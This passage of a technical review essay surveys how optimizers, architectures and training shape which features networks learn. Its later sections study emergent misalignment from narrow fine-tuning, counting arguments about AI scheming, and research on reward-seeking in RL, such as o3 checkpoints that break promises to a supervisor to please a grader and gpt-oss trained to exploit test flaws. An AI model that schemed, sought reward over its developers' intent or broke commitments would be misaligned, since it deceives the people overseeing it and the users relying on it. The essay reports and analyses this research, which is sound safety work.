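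More data made the transformer worse when the number of training steps was fixed. Given new examples at every step, it failed on features longer than 10 bits. With 80,000 examples of an 18-bit feature, it reached only 50.6 percent accuracy on its training set, so the problem was slow optimization, not overfitting. When larger datasets were given more steps, the longest feature it could learn rose from 14 bits with 2,400 examples to 20 bits with 240,000. A purely volume-based account, which treats training as random sampling of weights, does not explain why extra clean data would hurt.

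In one set of experiments, Paren then combined an 8-bit feature that was right 85 percent of the time with another feature that varied in length and reliability. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the better feature in every case, provided the transformer was trained for more steps on larger datasets. This result fits the compression account.

In another set, five short features were each right 60 percent of the time and one longer feature was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted about 99.9 percent of the training labels but usually failed to use the longer feature when it had 10 or more bits. With unlimited new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse. The transformer could no longer memorize the training set, and it also failed to learn the longer feature.

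The transformers generally handled noisy labels better, while the MLPs handled long features better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the transformer had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used a different learning rate and more regularization.

### Adam, Muon and the choice of feature

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with random sampling and concluded that the optimizer's influence is secondary. Shortcuts are a harder test of this view, because two networks that agree on ordinary test data can disagree completely on data where the shortcut fails.

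Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues compared gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025). Their theory uses data much like the three-point example, but with random spread around each point. The best boundary for this data is bent. They proved that gradient descent turns every neuron toward the first coordinate and learns a straight boundary. Sign descent, a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, learns a bent one.

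Gradient descent and sign descent learn different boundaries because they treat small gradients differently. If a neuron's gradient is (0.5, 0.01), gradient descent moves it 50 times as far along the first coordinate as along the second. Sign descent moves it equally far along both, so a weak but consistent signal counts as much as a strong one. The proof assumes unlimited data, fixed outgoing weights and a linear loss, but experiments without these assumptions gave similar boundaries.

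On new data from the same source, Adam's advantage in that task was 0.32 percentage points. It was much larger in tests where shortcuts failed. In one such test, networks learned to tell the digit 0, marked with a red patch, from 1 and 2, marked with a green patch. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the patch colors at test time, accuracy was 66.6 percent with SGD and 86 percent with Adam.

They also used the digit-and-photograph images, with the digit now right 95 percent of the time and the photograph always right. The table gives accuracy on the worst of four groups, defined by the classes of the digit and the photograph:

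| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.81% | 14.17% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.66% | 20.63% |
| Original images, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.04% | 84.66% |

Both optimizers produced networks that relied heavily on the digit. The last row shows that their hidden layers still contained much of the information needed to classify the photographs, so a network can learn a feature but hardly use it. Adam also did better in the worst group on two image and two text benchmarks.

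Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the better optimizer depends on the shortcut. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent from small weights learns strong modes first. A simplified Muon evens out the size of its updates across directions, so all modes grow at the same speed and the weaker ones finish first because they have less far to go. A mode of strength 3 then takes about 1.7 times as long to learn as a mode of strength 1.

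Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that identified the digit. A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the digit's shape for longer, while one trained with Muon began using the pixel early and ended up relying on it more. They then varied the pixel's brightness and compared the best accuracy each optimizer reached on images without the pixel. SGD, which learns the strongest feature first, did better when the pixel was faint and the digit's shape was the stronger feature. Muon did better when the pixel was bright enough to be the stronger feature.

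Brightness does not change how complicated the pixel rule is, so the reversal is hard to explain by simplicity alone. The reversal fits an account based on the order in which the network learns features, provided that this order depends on the optimizer.

Muon can also miss a structure that several tasks share. In one experiment, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and a common hidden layer passed them to seven outputs. Training covered 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output. Networks trained with SGD and with the simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network gave the right answers for the other 35. Its hidden layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires.

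A small transformer gave a similar result when it learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. Trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as a step of 2, but trained with Muon, it handled −2 poorly. These tasks are tiny, and Dragutinović and colleagues say that how Muon behaves at larger scale remains an open question.

### How long training remembers its starting weights

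An optimizer's bias also depends on the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the influence of the initial weights survives training. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with initial weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5. Batch normalization largely cancels the effect of weight scale on the function the network computes, so the parameter-function map should be nearly the same at every scale.

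With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128, SGD fitted more than 99.5 percent of the training labels at every scale. Test accuracy nevertheless fell from 85.0 percent at the smallest scale to 58.6 percent at the largest. The spread between the best and worst scales was far smaller with other optimizers:

| Training method | Spread in test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
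| Adam | 4.3 points |
| AdamW | 4.7 points |
| Muon | 4.0 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 with strong weight decay | 0.3 points |
| SGD, standard tuned settings | 0.0 points |

The standard settings included a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, and training with them reached 94.2 percent accuracy. Extending the low-learning-rate run from 300 to 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) hardly reduced its spread.

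Das and colleagues attribute this to the total amount of regularization during training. The regularization from SGD noise depends on the sum of the squared learning rates over all training steps, divided by the batch size. Training 17 times as long multiplies this quantity by 17, while raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies it by 100. With batches of 16, a tenfold increase in the learning rate cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points. With batches of 128, the spread was still 23.8 points after the increase, so large batches also needed weight decay or an even higher learning rate.

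These results limit what a comparison of optimizers can show, because SGD looks very different from Adam at a low learning rate but much less so with well-chosen settings. They also don't rule out a role for the parameter-function map, because training could erase the effect of the initial weights' scale without removing a preference for simple functions. Das and colleagues measured only the effect of scale, on ordinary test images without a planted shortcut.

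### Changing the activation function

If architecture is the main source of the preference for simple features, changing the architecture should change which feature a network uses. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by replacing the ReLU with learned activation functions. They defined each function by its values at about 50 points, with straight lines between them. An inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve accuracy on validation data.

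For ordinary image classification, the search yielded little improvement. Starting from a ReLU, it produced a smooth variant close to one already in wide use. The gains were larger on tabular data, where the learned activation functions allowed sharper changes in the output and closed the gap with decision trees. On modular addition, these functions made learning about ten times as fast and nearly eliminated grokking.

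To study shortcuts, Teney and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, where both the digit and the photograph predicted the label. A ReLU network relied on the digit and did no better than chance (10 percent) when only the photograph was informative. With the same training images, one learned activation function shifted the network toward photographs and another shifted it toward digits. Finding these functions required validation images in which only one half predicted the label, so the method depends on knowing which feature is the shortcut.

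Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple features comes from the architecture and is not an inevitable effect of SGD. In their tabular experiments, random changes to the weights of the best networks usually produced more complex functions than the same changes to ReLU networks, as the volume account would predict. But a new activation function also changes the gradients, so the experiments do not separate the two explanations. The amount of training also mattered, since even with the activation function chosen to favor photographs, a network that trained long enough came to rely mainly on the digits.

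## Do these accounts predict how language models generalize?

Developers build a large language model in stages. Pretraining trains a transformer to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on smaller sets of example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL) rewards answers that a grader scores highly. Many different models could do equally well at each stage and still behave differently on other inputs. But most of the theory describes small networks that start from random weights, while fine-tuning and RL start from weights that already encode a great deal. Which theory applies depends partly on how much these later stages change the model's features.

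### Is fine-tuning lazy?

Fine-tuning could be lazy even if pretraining is not. A kernel computed from the pretrained weights could then predict how fine-tuning on one prompt changes the answer to another.

Some evidence from reinforcement learning appears to support these accounts. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) examined eight models and seven training algorithms. The rank-one part of the weight change grew linearly during training and recovered over 99 percent of the improvement in reasoning. Extrapolating from early checkpoints (saved copies of the model) made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96 percent of the reasoning performance.

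A network's features can change even when its weights move in a straight line, so a linear path through weight space is not enough to establish a lazy regime. In the one-weight model α(w² − 1), for example, the weight can only move along a line, yet with α = 0.1 the output's sensitivity to the weight more than triples during training.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a narrow domain shifts a model's activations (the values its layers compute) even on the first few tokens of random text. Adding this shift to the activations makes the model write text that resembles the fine-tuning data. But a shift that is the same for every input can leave the model's sensitivity to its weights nearly unchanged, so this finding also leaves open whether the model's linearization would generalize the same way. A direct test would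 compare the fine-tuned model's answers on new prompts with those of its linearization.

The volume account may also work better near pretrained weights than across all of weight space. *Neural Thickets* (2026) applies Guess and Check there, randomly changing the weights, keeping the versions that do well on a task and combining their predictions. It finds that weights specialized for various tasks are dense in this region. Pretraining may therefore bring a model to a region where random search works, even if random search could never have found that region. However, good performance on one task does not show that the sampled models behave like trained ones on other tasks.

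### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on harmful answers from one domain, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The medical examples fit at least two rules, "give bad advice" and "give bad advice on medical questions", and the model often learns something close to the first.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that experts surveyed before the discovery of emergent misalignment was published had not expected it. The study produced the effect in three model families and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights. A single rank-one LoRA adapter, a small trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix, was enough to produce it. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, such an adapter has 10,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million.

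*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* compares the two rules directly. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. It still became broadly misaligned when good advice from other domains was mixed in and only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. With a smaller share of bad advice, it learned neither behavior well.

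The researchers eventually obtained a narrow solution by penalizing changes in the model's answers outside medicine. They measured these changes with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65 percent of medical questions but gave no misaligned answers on the general test. With a weaker penalty, a model could appear misaligned only in medicine, but scaling up its weight change revealed the general misalignment.

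They then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

| Comparison | Result | Account it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss at different sizes of weight change | The general solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller norm | Norm |
| Rise in loss when noise is added to the trained parameters | The general solution's loss rises more slowly | Volume, near one solution |
| Further training without the penalty | The narrow solution turns into the general one | Training path |

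All three results favor the general solution, but they are not independent. The noise test replaces the trained parameters x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is at right angles to x. If y has the same length as x, a solution with a larger norm receives more noise at the same ε. The narrow solution may then look less stable partly because its norm is larger.

The general solution also fits the training data better than the narrow one, so the loss itself favors it and its advantage is not purely implicit bias. One explanation from the post's discussion is that the narrow rule requires the model to decide whether each question is medical, and any uncertainty raises the loss. Giving the expected bad answer a probability of 95 percent adds 0.05 to the loss, while giving it 1 percent adds 4.6, so one serious mistake adds as much as 90 cases of mild uncertainty. A model that always gives bad advice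 avoids both increases.

But models are usually good at recognizing medical questions. The narrow solution was also trained with an extra penalty, which may partly explain its higher loss on medical data. The reversion test shows that the narrow solution is unstable once the penalty is removed. Training a generally misaligned model with the penalty eventually makes its misalignment narrow, so in these experiments the objective affects the outcome more than the starting solution does.

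In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for other solutions by trying 29 learning schedules on one model and one training domain. None produced better general alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This is evidence against a large effect of the schedule, but changing the optimizer might matter more.

Ease of learning is harder to judge from final norms. The comparison of narrow and general solutions also trained steering vectors, each a single vector added to a layer's activations. LoRA adapters went through a sudden transition during training, but steering vectors did not. The researchers attribute this to several components learning together, which fits the slow start and later acceleration of two-layer linear networks.

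Most of these comparisons do not explain why such a small change can produce a general tendency toward bad answers. One plausible explanation is that the model learned a relevant feature in pretraining. A character in a story who harms people in one way often harms them in others, so a single feature can help predict all of this behavior. Fine-tuning can then strengthen this existing feature.

Two findings support this explanation by suggesting that a model's existing features affect what transfers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could predict a fine-tuned model's performance on individual alignment questions from the activations those questions produced before fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) taught models aligned answers to several tasks in five synthetic domains, then fine-tuned them on misaligned answers from one domain. Misalignment spread further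 into the other domains on tasks the aligned model had learned well.

The strength of emergent misalignment is in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) initially found that a few aligned examples could reverse it almost immediately, but much of this recovery depended on differences in response length between the datasets. When the lengths were equal, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. Response length may have acted as a shortcut feature that let the model switch behavior without learning the intended distinction.

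Misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that scores for the same answers can vary substantially between judges, and that common measures can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Its benchmark therefore compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and tests eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately. It is still an open question why narrow training generalizes so broadly.

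### Counting arguments about scheming

Emergent misalignment is usually visible in a model's answers. Scheming would be harder to detect, because a scheming model does well in training in order to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument for expecting scheming. A model that does well without scheming needs fairly specific goals, but almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to cooperate during training and pursue that goal later. If many more high-scoring models scheme than don't, training might be likely to find one that does. Carlsmith puts more weight on the weaker claim that, because so many possible goals could lead to scheming, it is a serious risk unless there is evidence against it.

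Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning predicts severe overfitting. In the seven-bit Boolean experiment, counting every fitting function equally predicts chance performance on new inputs, but the trained networks generalized well on simple targets.

This objection does not rule out a count that weights functions by their volume in parameter space. Suppose one honest policy takes 20 bits to describe and 1,000 scheming policies take 35 bits each, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. If these are the only policies that fit the training data, the probability of scheming depends on how much the network favors short descriptions:

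| Weight given to a policy of length K | Probability of scheming |
|---|---|
| The same for every policy | 99.9% |
| 2^(−0.6K) | 66% |
| 2^(−K) | 3% |

The description lengths matter just as much. If each scheming policy took only 25 bits to describe, the probability in the last row would be 97 percent. Nobody has measured these lengths or volumes for large language models. A scheming policy could have a very simple goal, but it would also have to compute how to act during training to reach that goal later.

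The count also depends on which policies count as different. If a thousand scheming policies have different goals but behave identically on every training and test prompt, they are one function on those prompts. Belrose and Pope also question whether a network has a separate place for a goal. If it doesn't, listing possible goals may be a poor way to count possible networks.

The training path may matter more than either count. A model could acquire a long-term goal, learn that cooperating protects that goal, and then keep it while improving its score. Or honest behavior could fit the training data before the model learned to scheme, leaving little error to drive further change. Carlsmith considers several such paths. On this view, the probability of scheming depends on when each tendency appears and how training changes it, which the volume hypothesis would not tell us even if it were true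 for image classifiers.

### Traits that reinforcement learning strengthens

Researchers can measure a related tendency, reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. During training, a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions can behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

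One experiment used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Two copies of each checkpoint were fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, while the other set reverses these preferences. The models then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

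| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar pattern appeared in 14 coding evaluations of harmless style preferences, such as the choice of quotation marks. Over the run, models increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, though the strength of this trend varied between tasks. The invented documents may also have made models more honest in general, because both sets lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises.

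Training that rewarded cheating had a larger effect. Versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to exploit flaws in their tests shifted toward the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with checkpoints from before and after RL, and did not find the effect.

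A toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how reward-seeking could spread. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't. If a fraction p of attempts are reward-seeking, the average reward is

J = p·s_R + (1 − p)·s_L

where s_R is the average reward for reward-seeking attempts and s_L is the average for the others, which rely on skills specific to the task. Training adjusts both skills as well as p. If z is the log-odds of reward-seeking, ln(p/(1 − p)), gradient ascent on J gives

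dz/dt = αp(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

where α is a learning rate. Reward-seeking spreads while it earns more than the alternative, but slowly at first, because a model rarely tries it and so gets little feedback about it. With the same difference in reward, z grows about 250 times as fast at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which RL amplifies tendencies that are already common in the starting model.

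Local skills improve in the meantime, which reduces the advantage of reward-seeking, but a larger variety of training environments can keep local skills from catching up. If a fixed number of training steps is split evenly between 100 environments instead of one, local skills that don't transfer each get only a hundredth of the practice. But if reward-seeking transfers perfectly, practice in any environment strengthens it in all of them. It can therefore become common before the local skills are good enough to replace it.

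In simulations of the toy model, reward-seeking could win even from a very low starting probability, given enough environments. The number required formed a nearly straight line against the starting probability on a log-log plot. This also held when environments differed and skills transferred more easily between similar ones. The simulations assume that reward-seeking earns more on average at the start and transfers at least as well as local skills. The second assumption may fail for general skills such as arithmetic, which transfer widely without reasoning about reward.

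Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses the same problem with a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues verified the framework empirically on several RL pipelines and models. The o3 experiment does not test the toy model's prediction about variety, because it tracked one run over time instead of comparing runs with different mixes of environments.

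Even if variety favors motivations that transfer well, reward-seeking need not be the one that spreads. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several simple motivations that training would favor equally. Developers may also be able to make intended motivations nearly as successful, for example through inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that the rewarded behavior no longer conflicts with them. Selection pressure therefore narrows the range of possible motivations but does not determine which one a model learns.

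Experiments with simpler agents suggest that a feature's salience also influences generalization. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and found that salient features drove how they generalized to over 250 new environments. This resembles the results on shortcut features, where a feature's strength could matter as much as its reliability.

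### From mathematical features to honesty

Most of the mathematics of implicit bias is hard to connect to traits such as honesty, an objection Quintin Pope made in a review of research on the inductive biases of SGD. Researchers can rank the functions that a newly initialized network's NTK favors by their frequency, but they have no obvious way to tell which ones would make a language model deceptive. The same problem applies to rank, norm and the number of ReLU neurons. A short program or a small weight change could produce either honest or dishonest behavior.

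Pope suggested studying the NTKs of pretrained language models instead. Their features already reflect meaningful differences between texts, so they might be easier to relate to traits. For example, researchers could compute how much a training step on a dishonest answer about medicine would affect answers about finance, then fine-tune the model and check the prediction. Pope expected this to be very difficult for a real language model, and the calculation would be less accurate if fine-tuning changed the kernel.

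Another approach is to start from behavior and look for units that training acts on. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) recommends describing language models in terms that match their training dynamics. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions, perhaps only in some contexts. The toy model of reward-seeking works at this level, tracking how often a pattern occurs, how much reward it brings and how well it transfers, none of which requires listing every function the network could compute.

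Predictions at this level are still weak. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports a contest to predict how training a model toward or away from each of 24 traits would change the others. Scores were rank correlations between predicted and measured changes, and measurement noise limited them to an estimated maximum of 0.85. The best entry scored 0.36 when its blank predictions were ignored, but 0.28 when blanks counted as predictions of no change. Under the second rule, a hypothesis based on human psychology came first with 0.30. These scores are well above chance but leave most of the pattern unexplained.

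### Data and the theory of training

A more fundamental objection is that the data determine how a language model generalizes and that the theory of training adds little. The random-label experiment supports part of this view, because the same network and optimizer can learn useful patterns or memorize noise, depending on the labels. Emergent misalignment may likewise depend on which kinds of bad behavior occur together in the pretraining text. A theory that ignores those associations could not predict which behaviors will spread together.

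What a model learns also depends on its optimizer and architecture. On the same images with a planted shortcut, SGD and Adam produced networks with very different accuracy on the worst group. On parity tasks, transformers and fully connected networks needed different amounts of data and training. Optimizers and architectures may matter less after extensive pretraining, but researchers have to test that experimentally.

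Simon and colleagues reply to skeptics by proposing a theory they call learning mechanics, which treats data as one of four parts of the learning process, along with architecture, objective and learning rule. They concede that data distributions are complex and "have defied simple characterization", but they hope the theory will provide predictive tools for designing datasets and rigorous foundations for AI safety.

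Simon and colleagues offer a more limited answer to the problem of describing traits. Learning mechanics would describe overall properties of training, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas without following every molecule. They expect it to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside trained networks. The theory could explain how these computations form, and interpretability could identify which ones affect honesty. So far, the practical uses they cite include scaling laws for allocating compute, ways to transfer training settings from small models to large ones, optimizers, and methods for tracing a model's behavior to its training data. The last of these comes closest to explaining why a model acquires a particular trait.
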